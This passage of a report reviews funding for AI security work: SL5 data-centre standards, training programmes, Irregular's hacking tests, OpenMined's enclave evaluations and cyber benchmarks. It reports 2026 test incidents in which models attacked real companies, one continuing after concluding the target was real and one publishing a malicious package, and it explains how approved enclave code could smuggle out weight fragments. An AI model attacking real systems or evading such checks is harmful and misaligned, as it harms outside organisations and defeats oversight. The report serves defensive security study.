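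That might be enough for a research team, but not for a public chatbot. To serve 100,000 people at once at the same speed, the link would have to carry 20 megabytes per second, and at that rate an attacker could copy out the entire model in about 14 hours. If the model isn't much larger than the outputs its users need, the company must find another way to protect it. In 2025 Thiergart still listed it as an open question whether a company could run its models for users at SL5.

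The calculation also overstates the protection. A thief who can compress the weights to a quarter of their size needs only a quarter of the time. If a company keeps the same model in four enclaves, an intruder with access to all of them can take a different quarter from each. A cautious company would therefore base the cap on the smallest useful copy and on all its enclaves together.

The Task Force suggests ways to work within a low cap. The company can strip a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave, or combine results inside the enclave and send out only the totals. It can also move systems that need a lot of data into the enclave. To transfer the weights to another site, staff would carry them on encrypted disks, because enclaves may not have a direct network connection. This would make it hard to train one model across several sites, a problem the Task Force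 has not resolved.

An auditor could inspect the limiting device, push data through it and compare the measured rate with the size of the model. But the auditor couldn't fail a company for setting the cap too high, because version 0.1 describes the kind of device to install but contains no threshold. It also doesn't specify how often to test the device.

RAND's experts disagree about the limit's value. Writing it into a standard doesn't settle the dispute, though a prototype could. At MATS, the Task Force plans to measure how productive researchers are when working on an isolated network.

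### What version 0.1 leaves open

Certification is the largest gap for anyone who wants to rely on a company's claim to meet SL5. Version 0.1 lets a company's own chief security officer or site manager certify its Red Zones. The Task Force says it has not resolved whether this provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. If it doesn't, an insurer, a regulator or a donor would have little evidence beyond the company's own statement.

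Some of the technology may not be ready in time. The Task Force doesn't know whether suitable accelerators will be available, or whether chips can verify an entire training job and not just each piece of code in it. Screening data for hidden attacks is even harder. The standard requires companies to examine everything a model might take in, including text, images and code, but it also states that the best available defences are insufficient against sophisticated attackers, so a company could meet the requirement and remain exposed.

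Other questions are about cost and law. The Task Force hasn't decided whether racks need the full 100 decibels of shielding, or whether a Weight Enclave needs its own building, room or rack. It has no equivalent screening standard for foreign staff. It also doesn't know how much of the monitoring it wants would be allowed under privacy laws in Illinois and in California, where many of the engineers concerned work.

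The team hopes to answer some of this by building mock SL5 data centres. According to MATS, it is prototyping them in coordination with frontier developers, and its work has involved more than 100 security specialists. Simplify describes a mock data centre of one to two megawatts. A site of that size could show whether the doors, limiters and shielded racks work together, but not what they would cost across a full training cluster.

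### The SL3 standard and a national sprint

RAND has worked on a standard for a lower level, SL3. The programme in NIST (2026), for a July workshop on AI data centre security, lists Jair Aguirre's talk "RAND SL3 Standard" in the same session as Thiergart's on the SL5 overlay. Bennett Tomlinson of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) presented a framework for a data centre security standard in that session. Luis Cosio of the SL5 team was scheduled to present AI705, a companion overlay on the intelligence agencies' rules for secure rooms, the next day. Private groups had thus brought their work to the government's own standards-writers, though their inclusion in the programme does not mean that NIST endorsed it.

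Only the title of RAND's SL3 standard appears to be public, so individual controls can't be compared. RAND's experts agreed far more about SL3 than about SL5, so an SL3 standard would rest on firmer evidence and could be useful sooner. The SL5 text is still the better candidate for charitable money, because companies have the least commercial reason to stop the attackers it covers.

Sella Nevo, who led the 2024 RAND study, thinks private effort won't be enough at this level. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo's essay for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes a two- to three-year government programme coordinated by the National Security Council and the White House science office. Like the Task Force, Nevo wants the option of SL5, without an obligation to use it immediately.

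Under his proposal, DARPA would develop ways to rewrite insecure software, the Commerce Department would map the supply chain for AI hardware and software, and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, would design screening for staff. The NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA would run test attacks on important AI systems every quarter, using methods that commercial testers can't copy. These tests would provide evidence that a written standard or a company's own certificate can't.

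For buildings, Nevo suggests starting with a feasibility study, then building small pilot sites that can run models but not train the largest ones. In an emergency, the pilot sites could also house a model that turned out to be critical after training. Full-scale SL5 facilities would follow, which the government would own and run with private partners, as with the Energy Department's national laboratories.

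Nevo's case for public money covers backdoors as well as theft. If a foreign state plants a backdoor for use in a future war, the company that owns the model loses nothing in peacetime, so it has little reason to look for one. A company that spends heavily on security when its rivals do not also risks falling behind them.

He expects the full-scale facilities to cost tens of billions of dollars, far more than Coefficient Giving's budget for all its AI work. Donors could pay for designs, standards and perhaps a prototype, but not for the facilities themselves.

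### Who paid for the Task Force

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) doesn't name a funder on its Task Force page, but it says the organisation as a whole has support from foundations, other organisations, government bodies and individuals. Simplify reports that IST's annual report for 2025 credits Coefficient Giving for SL5, along with more than 100 contributors. This second-hand account gives no amount and leaves unclear whether the credit was for money, though that is the likeliest contribution from a grantmaker.

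The Foresight Institute lists the Task Force for 2026 under its "AI for Security" heading in San Francisco. The listing suggests some form of support, perhaps only a place to work, but gives no amount. Coefficient Giving may well have been a funder, but no public source establishes how much anyone paid for the standard.

In March 2025, the month the SL5 Task Force began, Open Philanthropy gave IST $240,597 for work on export controls for AI chips, which restrict the sale of advanced processors to other countries. This grant is not evidence that Open Philanthropy funded the Task Force, although the recipient, the date and the funder's interests all fit.

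Jaan Tallinn's reported gift of $400,000 to IST in 2024 raises a similar problem. Its purpose is unconfirmed, and it came before the Task Force existed. If the gift was unrestricted, some of it might have lasted into 2025 and helped start the Task Force, but IST also works on cybersecurity and on strategic stability between states. The gift is weak evidence of support for SL5 and shouldn't count towards its cost.

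### Small grants for general risk standards

Safety funders have also made small grants for standards that cover AI risk in general. The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, received $25,000 in 2021 and $200,000 in 2024. AI Standards Lab, a group that drafts material for official standards bodies, received $200,000. These grants total $425,000, a little over 1 per cent of the $32 million in gifts to RAND.

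The Berkeley centre has published a risk-management profile adapting NIST's voluntary AI risk framework for companies that build general-purpose AI models. AI Standards Lab has compiled a catalogue of risks from general-purpose AI and measures against them for standards writers. Both documents fit the subject of the grants, but the amounts alone don't show which parts of them the grants paid for.

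Both documents cover risk management in general rather than the protection of weights specifically, despite the Berkeley centre's name. Under a risk-management standard, a company identifies its dangers, decides who is responsible for them and records what it did. Theft is only one of those dangers, alongside biased outputs and misuse by customers. A company could follow this process carefully and still choose a weak defence against a foreign intelligence service, because it selects its own defences.

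## Training and recruiting security specialists

An SL5 data centre needs people who can build it, run it and find its flaws. Open Philanthropy knew from experience that such people are hard to hire. In February 2018 it began looking for a full-time information security expert to help its grantees, and by June 2019 it still hadn't found one.

### The search that failed

The new employee was to judge which security measures were feasible and how much they would deter attackers, help grantees adopt suitable measures, and build a field of specialists concerned with catastrophic risk. Zabel and Muehlhauser explained in their 2019 post why the search had gone badly. Security professionals kept telling them that it was a "seller's market". Talented people could manage large teams at technology companies for six- or seven-figure pay, while a job with a grantmaker would bring them little prestige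 in their profession. The job also didn't match a standard title such as chief information security officer, which made it less attractive to cautious candidates.

A higher salary would not have solved the other problems. Open Philanthropy's staff knew too little about the field to judge candidates confidently, and whoever they chose would learn where sensitive systems were weak. Grantees might also feel obliged to work with an adviser sent by their funder, even if they had doubts about that person.

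Zabel and Muehlhauser therefore suggested starting with people who already worried about catastrophic risk and could learn security. They expected these recruits to mind the drawbacks of the work less and to think harder about attacks by states. Their best guess was that recruits should train by joining a strong industry team, such as Google's, or perhaps an intelligence agency, such as America's NSA or Britain's GCHQ, although the people they consulted disagreed about this. They didn't propose that charities do the training. They recommended switching to security only to those who could accept not finding a directly relevant job within a couple of years.

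One reader commented under the post that it had led him to apply for a six-month rotation as a security engineer inside Google, which he was about to start.

### How many specialists the field needs

In 2019, Zabel and Muehlhauser estimated that work on catastrophic risk had room for roughly 3 to 15 people with substantial security experience, mostly in AI. They thought demand would more likely than not exceed 25 people within ten years (by June 2029), and considered it "plausible" that it would exceed 75 if AI projects grew and attacks on them became much more frequent and sophisticated.

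Nobody appears to have published a count of these jobs since. The best substitute is the membership of the SL5 Task Force, which Thiergart put at around 40 in May 2025. If most of those people hold the kind of job Zabel and Muehlhauser had in mind, demand passed 25 about four years early. But some members aren't security specialists, and many presumably take part alongside another job. The figure also leaves out specialists who never joined and vacancies, which count towards demand too.

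The higher figure depends on who is counted. More than 75 people probably already do security work at frontier developers. The number who chose the work because of catastrophic risk would be much smaller, and no public data could establish it. The first count matters more for protecting weights, because engineers' views on the future of AI don't affect how well their firewalls work.

In a standing call for training projects, Open Philanthropy said that it had already funded several programmes in alignment research and that security for frontier models might be "relatively neglected". Its example was an online course for software engineers who wanted to move into the field.

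### Teaching security to people worried about AI

Open Philanthropy gave $139,228 to Effective Altruism Israel for a pilot programme to develop security talent. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and many people in it worry about AI. The grant description doesn't include the programme's length, curriculum or number of places. The pilot's findings on whether such training deserves more money could have been more useful to other donors than the training itself, but none appear to be public.

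Longterm Wiki's *Conjecture — Cybersecurity Bootcamp* records a grant of $223,134 to Conjecture, a London AI company, for a four-week course for twenty participants, or about $11,200 a place. This was almost certainly the AI Security Bootcamp, held in London in August 2025. The organisers credited Open Philanthropy in their call for applications, the bootcamp also lasted four weeks, and its creator, Pranav Gade, is a research engineer at Conjecture.

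The London course was for AI safety researchers and engineers who knew machine learning but were new to security. According to *Apply to the AI Security Bootcamp* (2025), each day was to begin with a lecture or a close look at a serious vulnerability, followed by paired exercises until dinner and then reading for the next day. Subjects included cryptography, networks, the security of AI chips, and backdoors planted through a model's training data. In the last week, each participant would work with a mentor to build a defence, reproduce a known attack in a controlled setting or try to break into a system with permission. The organisers covered all expenses, which helps to explain the course's cost.

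Whether the course was worth $11,200 per participant depends on what the participants did next. If four of the twenty took up security work because of it, each recruit cost about $56,000. If only one did, that recruit cost the full $223,134, perhaps a year's pay for the kind of expert Open Philanthropy had failed to hire. Some participants may also have stayed in AI research and made their own projects harder to attack, a benefit not included in a count of new security jobs.

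The AI Security Forum's *Cybersecurity Bootcamp for AI Security* describes a similar course of two to six weeks that is free and requires no security background. Each day pairs a weakness with a defence, usually through a famous incident. For example, participants discuss the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, as a case where an intruder, once inside a network, can move freely. They then spend most of the day in a lab building a system that checks every access attempt. Other days cover secure enclaves for AI chips and the leaking signals that RAND assigned to SL4.

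A funder can also pay individuals to retrain on their own. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* funds study, internships and periods of exploration, and one of its hypothetical applicants is a software engineer who spends three months earning security certificates. None of the four recipients it profiles went into information security. The closest is Alexandra Souly, a former Microsoft engineer who joined the team at the UK's AI Security Institute that tests the safeguards of AI models. The other three work on biological risk, technical governance, and law. Coefficient Giving may have funded others to train in security, but it doesn't break down its grants by field.

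### Teaching AI to security professionals

The second AI Security Bootcamp reversed the approach by seeking security professionals with at least five years' experience and requiring no knowledge of AI, according to *Applications Open AI Security Bootcamp Singapore* (2026). The organisers cut the course from four weeks to seven days in April 2026, offered 10 to 12 places and asked most participants to pay for their own travel. The dates overlapped with Black Hat Asia, a large security conference, so some of their target applicants would already be in Singapore. One day included an analysis of RAND's report on model weights.

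The organisers didn't explain the change of audience, but it makes sense. An experienced defender can learn in a week how an AI company's systems differ from a bank's, but an AI researcher can't gain five years' experience of dealing with intruders in four weeks.

Nitzan Shulman, who led the security teaching in Singapore, is head of cybersecurity at the Heron AI Security Initiative, which has a fellowship for the same kind of recruit. *Heron AI Security Fellowship* (2025) describes four months of remote research in small teams for 8 to 30 hours a week, or roughly 140 to 520 hours in total. A participant at the lower end could keep a full-time job. Fellows needed a strong background in security or cryptography and worked towards a paper, a prototype or a technical report. They could choose projects on AI infrastructure, attacks on models or technical governance, according to *AI Security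 Fellowship*, a second notice for the programme.

The stipends were $1,000 to $2,000 for each stage of a project, far below what such people earn elsewhere, so Heron was asking for their spare time. This postpones the pay problem that Open Philanthropy met in 2018 but does not solve it, because a fellow who wants to continue full-time still needs an employer willing to match an industry salary.

Heron runs the fellowship with Apart Research, according to the application form, *Heron AI Security Fellowship*. Apart Research is a non-profit that finds talent through weekend hackathons and trains the best participants. In *How Apart Research would use marginal funding to scale AI* (2025), it estimates that its general fellowship costs about $5,000 per person, plus at least as much again in free computing from partners. That is less than half the cost of a place at the London bootcamp, mainly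 because the fellowship doesn't have to cover a month's food and lodging.

Zainab Ali Majid, a former Apart fellow, is an example of how this route can work. She came from digital forensics, the investigation of computer break-ins, and went on to co-found Asymmetric Security, which responds to real cyber incidents. She credits Apart with all her later work in AI security. MATS's *Asymmetric Security* lists her as a mentor whose trainees use data from those incidents to test how well AI models can defend systems. She is a single case, chosen by an organisation that was appealing for money, but she already had a security career when she arrived, so Apart only had to teach her about AI.

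Apart also runs a part-time fellowship with Atlas Computing on software whose behaviour can be specified and checked precisely. *Applications open for the Secure Program Synthesis* says this work is needed because AI has made code easy to produce, so the difficulty now lies in specifying what programs should do rather than in writing them.

### The security track at MATS

MATS has the most demanding entry requirements of these programmes. Its ten-week systems security track, scheduled to start on 28 September 2026, is for people with "real depth" in security or systems work, and knowledge of machine learning is optional. According to MATS's *Systems Security*, strong candidates in earlier groups came from company security teams, chip design, cryptography and government. Trainees should finish with something others can use, such as a security audit, a technical specification, a prototype defence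 or a demonstration of an attack.

Several of the projects continue work that RAND or the SL5 Task Force began. In one group, trainees look for unexpected ways to get information into or out of a data centre, including through power supplies and cooling equipment. In another, they help the Task Force build its prototype data centre and may work from its offices. The Task Force is using the programme partly to recruit engineers who could later lead a team or an organisation. Halcyon, which makes grants and investments, has trainees match the thousands of people in its contact database with jobs at companies it backs.

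Open Philanthropy names MATS among the training programmes it has funded, but the share spent on security isn't public. The security track will probably continue, since MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* includes security among the subjects for winter 2027.

### Policy fellows and subsidised experts

Officials also need some knowledge of security to write rules for AI companies or run a programme like the one Nevo proposes. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Policy Fellowship (2021)* records $246,564 for a fellowship in AI and cybersecurity policy, and the funder gave another $239,061 in 2022. The total of $485,625 is about a third more than the Israeli and Conjecture grants combined. The renewal suggests that Open Philanthropy was satisfied with the first year, although the grant descriptions don't include the number of fellows or what they studied.

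Open Philanthropy gave Wavefront Security $206,464 to provide subsidised services to non-profits. The grant did not train anyone, but the services resemble the practical help that the employee sought in 2018 was meant to give. An outside company can share a few experts among many clients, and a non-profit that distrusts the company can probably decline its services more easily than it could refuse help from its funder's staff.

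The public record of these programmes is thin even on basic facts.

| Programme | Evidence that it took place | Number of people | Latest known funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective Altruism Israel pilot | None public | Not public | Open Philanthropy |
| AI Security Bootcamp, London | Its organisers confirm it | 20 planned | Open Philanthropy |
| AI Security Bootcamp, Singapore | Call for applications | 10 to 12 planned | Not public |
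| AI Security Forum bootcamp | Syllabus and sign-up form | Not public | Not public |
| Heron fellowship | Call for applications | Not public | Not public |
| Georgetown fellowship | One renewal, in 2022 | Not public | Open Philanthropy |
| Wavefront Security services | None public | Not public | Open Philanthropy |

Nobody appears to have published the number of people who finished any of these programmes, or a list of the jobs they took afterwards.

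### Whether security is the scarce skill

The field may need people who build and run computer systems well more than it needs security specialists, though most of these programmes assume a shortage of specialists. An organisation with a competent technology team and one security specialist is likely to be safer than one with several specialists and nobody to maintain its machines. Groups that study AI risk also need infrastructure engineers for other work, such as running the cloud systems on which they test models. If these engineers leave to retrain in security, the field could lose skills it needs and gain beginners in security.

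The objection is persuasive for small non-profits, because a good systems engineer can do much of what RAND requires at SL1 and SL2. It is weaker for a frontier developer facing a foreign intelligence service. That developer needs people who understand how equipment leaks signals, how chips are designed or how professional spies work, and a general engineer can't learn this from a checklist.

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers with a large social benefit, took the opposite view in 2023. In *Why we're adding information security to our list of priority career paths*, it wrote that staff at AI companies and other important organisations had often told it that security jobs mattered and were hard to fill. This is direct evidence of a shortage, but employers may say the same about infrastructure engineers, and 80,000 Hours doesn't compare the two.

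Its other main argument is that retraining carries little personal risk. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expected the number of information security analysts to grow by 35 per cent between 2021 and 2031, so people who never find a job at a high-impact organisation can still use their skills elsewhere. This strong demand is less reassuring for donors, because it also makes it harder for charities to keep trainees. If someone completes a free bootcamp and then joins a bank, they gain a better career, but the donor has paid for the bank's security.

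The two sides disagree less in practice than they appear to. MATS accepts infrastructure engineers and low-level software specialists for its security track, provided they can reason carefully about what an attacker would do. A short bootcamp can also be useful to engineers who don't plan to change profession. It won't make them experts on state espionage, but it may help them build systems with fewer vulnerabilities and recognise when they need an expert.

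### Measuring whether the training worked

A useful record would start with how many people began and finished each course and what work they were doing a year later. It would separate those who protect AI systems from those who study alignment, do general security work or have left the field. It would also cover similar people who didn't get a place, since some trainees would have changed careers anyway.

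MATS publishes more data than the others. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* reports that the programme has 527 alumni and that 80 per cent of those who finished before 2025 work in "AI safety/security". Because that category includes both alignment researchers and data centre engineers, the figure does not show how many alumni work in security.

MATS also surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. It warns that successful and engaged people were more likely to answer, and treats the results as an upper bound on its effect. The results need further caution because the employment categories overlap. In one recent group of 18 respondents, 94 per cent are listed as working for an AI safety organisation and 100 per cent for a frontier developer, so 17 people must count as both. The written summary also ranks professional connections and a stronger CV above skills as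 benefits of the programme, although more respondents credited it with better research or technical skills (32) than with a stronger CV (30) or connections (24).

Apart reports 105 fellows and 30 placements at more than 20 organisations. These totals can't be used to calculate a placement rate for fellows, because at least one placement Apart describes came mainly from a hackathon project. Apart also doesn't separate security work from other subjects in the totals.

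Some academic courses include a formal evaluation. *SecureAI* describes security and privacy training for 78 people who work with AI, run as twelve workshops in 2024 and then as six in early 2025. The organisers evaluated the training with surveys, which can show whether participants think they learned something and perhaps whether a shorter course works as well, but not whether anyone later used the knowledge to protect a model.

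MATS is in the best position to make a fair comparison. It received about 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 programme and made about 120 offers, so the people it chose might well have succeeded without it. But it also scored many applicants and kept ranked waiting lists, so it could compare where people just above and just below the cutoff were working a year later.

A single bootcamp of twenty people is too small for a reliable comparison between participants and applicants who narrowly missed a place. If five participants took security jobs and only two of twenty rejected applicants did, the difference could easily be chance. Coefficient Giving could get a clearer answer by asking every training programme it funds to collect the same few facts about both groups, and then combining the results.

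## Grants for security companies, tools and hacking tests

Software and tests are easier to trace than training because outsiders can sometimes see who uses them. Open Philanthropy spent about $34 million on such work: $6.8 million for Pattern Labs, a security company; $16.9 million for OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for confidential testing; and $10.5 million for five benchmarks of AI hacking ability. This was slightly more than the $32 million it gave to RAND.

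### What Pattern Labs built

In February 2024, Open Philanthropy gave Pattern Labs a two-year grant for "software and analysis" about the security risks of advanced technologies. Open Philanthropy did not name a product, so the grant may have helped fund anything the company made before early 2026. Three months after the grant, RAND published a study of the theft of AI model weights that Dan Lahav, the head of Pattern Labs, had helped to write.

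Most of the company's published work measures how well AI models can attack computer systems. In February 2025 it released SOLVE, a system for scoring how hard a software flaw is to find and exploit. The company, now called Irregular, says it tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet that month, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini by April and GPT-5 by August. It tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on 48 challenges, including attacks on websites, cryptography and networks. It also says several leading developers were using its testing platform by March 2025.

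One paper is directly about protecting weights. In June 2025 the company and Anthropic described a way to run models with confidential computing, which would shield both the weights and users' data. RAND's experts had overwhelmingly favoured this technology as the next step. The tests have also helped defenders slightly by revealing three previously unknown flaws in two real programs, Soft Serve and QuickJS. Both now have patches.

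In September 2025, while the grant was still running, Irregular (2025) announced $80 million of investment led by the venture capital firms Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. It also reported millions of dollars in annual revenue. The news site ComplexDiscovery gives the company's reported valuation as $450 million. The investors had provided nearly twelve times as much as Open Philanthropy, whose grant page mentions neither a stake in the company nor repayment.

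### Tests that reached real companies

In 2026, models from four developers broke into outside systems during tests involving Irregular. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of text. The models could reach real systems because a fault in the set-up had left a path to the internet open.

| Developer | Disclosure in 2026 | What the models reached |
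|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | Systems of three organisations |
| OpenAI | 4 August | A real website with the fictional target's name |
| Meta | 5 August | Another company's online service |
| Google | 18 September | Systems of three companies |

Anthropic has published the most detail, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company reports that it searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had attacked real targets. Anthropic had told the models in the prompt that they had no internet access. In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the simulated company but found a real website with the same name. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but continued the attack.

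In another run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. In the sixth run, an unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Less is public about the other cases. Gold (2026) reported for CNN, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, that Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" and said its Muse Spark model had exploited a security flaw at another company. Google's Gemini guessed a password at one company and used credentials from public repositories to enter two others, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. OpenAI's case was separate from the better-known attack on Hugging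 Face, a platform that hosts AI models, as Hamit (2026) explains in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's models got out of a sealed environment through a previously unknown flaw, whereas in Irregular's test the way out was already open.

Irregular traces the public disclosures to a single test scenario, in which a model helps a malicious employee steal from a company's database. *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that Irregular's engineers invented a name for the target without noticing that it matched a real web address. They gave the models the simulated target's addresses, but a few models attacked the real site instead.

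This explains the four Opus 4.7 runs, OpenAI's case and at least one of Google's. It doesn't explain the PyPI package or the scan of 9,000 targets, because Anthropic attributes each of its three incidents to a different scenario. More likely, several scenarios shared one fault, the open internet connection. Irregular blames internet controls for most of the problems it found.

In November, Lahav gave a fuller explanation, attributing the incidents to human error and time pressure and saying that staff had not set up the isolation as intended, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to test a model, and a job involves at least thousands of simulations. Lahav called the fix "very straightforward" and said it had taken a day. A fault that easy to fix should also have been easy to find, yet it went unnoticed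 for months. Anthropic's earliest case in the July report dates from April. Anthropic found it only on 23 July, when OpenAI's Hugging Face disclosure led it to check its records, and told Irregular four days later.

Irregular puts the rate of such incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. At that upper limit, a company that runs 100,000 simulations would expect about ten incidents. The count may also be incomplete, because Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in records that its first search had missed. That incident should count toward Irregular's total only if there is evidence that Irregular ran the test.

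Open Philanthropy's grant helped build the company that ran the tests that went wrong, but it probably didn't pay for those tests. The two-year grant began in February 2024, so it ended in February 2026, before the cases known to involve Irregular.

### From grantee to supplier

A donor can count Irregular's growth as a success, since AI developers now pay for a service that a charity once subsidised. Another general grant would mostly replace money that clients or investors would provide. Some of the company's work, such as public scoring methods or tests of models whose developers don't want them tested, may still lack a paying customer. If Coefficient Giving wanted more of that work, it could make a grant specifically for it.

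A security company may not be able to judge its clients freely if they would be hard to replace. Irregular's clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and few other developers are that large. Outsiders also depend on those clients to make problems public. Irregular notified all the affected developers in late July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Google confirmed its case seven weeks later, after the Wall Street Journal had reported it, and said it had not needed to announce the case because its safety checks had worked. Irregular published its account only after all the relevant clients had commented.

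Confidentiality of this kind is normal in security work, and Irregular would see few unreleased models without it. Sequoia has described Irregular's position inside the developers as "unprecedented access". There is no public evidence that Irregular has softened a result to please a client, but its public statements in August did not mention that Gemini had broken into three companies. A donor could reduce this problem by funding tests only if the tester may publish serious incidents after a fixed delay, although developers might then refuse to take part.

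Developers' reliance on the same supplier is a separate risk. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, connects all four developers' breaches to one supplier. Four developers with separate testers would probably have made different mistakes, and one tester's method might have exposed another's fault. Anthropic has since asked the non-profit METR to review its incidents. Grants can keep alternatives like METR available even when the largest supplier no longer needs grants.

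Lahav also doesn't appear to share the fear that motivates his former funder. He told the conference in November that the chance of human extinction by the end of the decade was "very close to zero". This doesn't necessarily make his company's tests worse, but donors can't assume that a company will keep following its donors' priorities once it has other sources of money.

### Testing a model without seeing it

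OpenMined's software, PySyft, is meant to let an outside tester evaluate a developer's model without the tester seeing the weights or the developer seeing the test questions. A developer that sends its model to a tester risks losing the weights. If the tester sends its questions to the developer instead, the developer might train a later model on them, and a good score would then mean little.

Open Philanthropy says it supported the organisation in April 2022 and gave it $6 million in September 2023. The organisation received another $10,943,400 in 2025, to be spent over two years. Good Ventures says the 2025 grant is for using "PySyft and secure enclaves for frontier model evaluations", a far more precise description than the one for the Pattern Labs grant.

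OpenMined tested the method in 2024 with Anthropic and the British government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the procedure. Each organisation kept its confidential material on its own server and provided a made-up substitute in the same format. A researcher used the substitutes to write a test program and submitted it with rules about which data it could use, how it could run and who would receive the output. Both organisations then read the program and signed their approval.

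They also needed to know that the enclave would run that program and nothing else. The processor uses a built-in key to sign a record of every layer of software, from the start-up code to the test program. A checking service compares this record with the versions both sides expect, a step called attestation. If someone had changed the program to save a copy of the model, the record would not match and either side could refuse to continue.

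After this check, the model and the questions were encrypted and sent to the enclave. The program ran there, only the researcher received the result, and the system shut down the enclave and removed any remaining data. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call, but the transfer and computation took only 71 seconds of that, so the process mainly required people's time. The pilot involved no real secrets, because Anthropic used GPT-2, an old public model, and the institute used five rows of a biology dataset.

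In *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, OpenMined reports that Google DeepMind let two outside testers, AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute, examine Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in a later trial. They used unpublished questions from the Singapore institute and MLCommons, an industry group that produces AI benchmarks. According to OpenMined, the testers could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or answers.

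OpenMined credits several years of support from Coefficient Giving with taking the work from early prototypes to this trial. Grantees have reason to credit their funders, and OpenMined also names Google, Microsoft, Meta and others as early supporters. But the grant's stated purpose matches what OpenMined delivered, which makes the link between the grant and the result unusually clear. Flash-Lite is one of Google's smaller models, so the trial doesn't show that a developer would do the same with its most valuable one.

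### Where the enclave can fail

Attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is harmless. A tester could submit code that reports a score with 20 decimal places and hides fragments of the weights in the last 15. If the reviewers miss this, the enclave will run the approved code and send the fragments out. Limits on the output reduce the danger, as the SL5 standard's cap on outgoing data does for a whole network. The researcher in the pilot could also use code packages written by other people, which makes a full review harder.

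The hardware may have flaws too. Trask and colleagues list several kinds of attack that have worked on earlier secure processors, including some that read signals leaking from the chip. They also warn that when a large model runs across many processors, the timing of messages between them could reveal proprietary information. RAND placed confidential computing at SL4 and defences against the most capable eavesdroppers at SL5, so an enclave alone shouldn't reassure a developer that expects a top-priority state operation against it.

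The two sides also have to trust somebody to check the processor's record. NVIDIA and Microsoft did this in the pilot. Another organisation could take over, but the two sides would then have to trust it instead.

A tester also needs to know that the model in the enclave is the one the developer sells. A developer that wanted a good result could supply a safer version, and the tester couldn't inspect the weights to find out. One remedy is for the developer to publish a digital fingerprint of the weights and prove that its public service runs a model with the same fingerprint. Open Philanthropy has funded research on a related approach, zero-knowledge proofs, which are a mathematical method of proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. Longterm Wiki's *University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign — Zero-knowledge Proofs for Secure AI Audits* records $615,000 over two years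 for Daniel Kang's work on these proofs. A developer might use them to show that a particular model produced a result while keeping the weights secret.

The 2024 pilot also left the model's architecture visible to the researcher. This didn't matter for GPT-2, but a developer may consider a new model's architecture nearly as sensitive as its weights. An enclave built to stop people from reading a model doesn't necessarily stop the model from reaching the internet, so a hacking test inside one would still need the kind of network controls that failed in Irregular's tests.

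Enclaves protect the weights most when the tester would otherwise receive a copy. If the tester would otherwise send questions to the developer's own servers, the weights would stay there anyway, and the enclave mainly helps by keeping the questions secret.

### Cybench and other hacking tests

In an early grant, Open Philanthropy gave $150,000 for the Berryville Institute's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, hoping the money would "help advance the field", according to Longterm Wiki. A taxonomy gives defenders a list of weaknesses to check but doesn't measure how well any system resists attack.

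The later and much larger grants treat AI as the attacker. The five for cyber benchmarks total $10,525,429, about 70 times the Berryville grant.

| Recipient | Amount | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford University | $2,937,000 | Cybersecurity abilities of AI agents |
| New York University | $2,077,350 | Ability to carry out cyber operations |
| Straumli | $400,000 | Ability to attack |
| University of Maryland | $1,721,079 | Cybersecurity abilities of language models |
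| University of California, Berkeley | $3,390,000 | Every stage of a cyberattack |

Open Philanthropy's grant pages give the amounts and aims of the grants to New York University, Straumli (for Paul Bricman's project) and the University of Maryland (for Yizheng Chen's). Good Ventures' *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark* and *New York University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark* date those two awards to July 2024. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Cyberoffense Benchmark* describes the largest grant, awarded in June 2025 for a project led by Dawn Song.

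None of the five descriptions names a finished benchmark. The Stanford grant most likely supported Cybench, a Stanford benchmark on the same subject, but how much of the cost it covered isn't public. Anthropic was using Cybench by February 2025, seven months after the award, so the team either started before the award or worked quickly.

Cybench consists of 40 capture-the-flag challenges. A model passes a challenge by finding the right flag, so a computer can grade it without an expert. People had competed on the same challenges, so testers also know how long people took to solve them. The speaker in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about the British institute's tests, calls Cybench useful for this reason. A model that solves only challenges people finish in ten minutes is much less worrying than one that solves the same number of day-long challenges.

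The same history is also a weakness, because competitors often publish their solutions, which may then end up in a model's training data. A high score can therefore reflect memorized solutions as well as skill.

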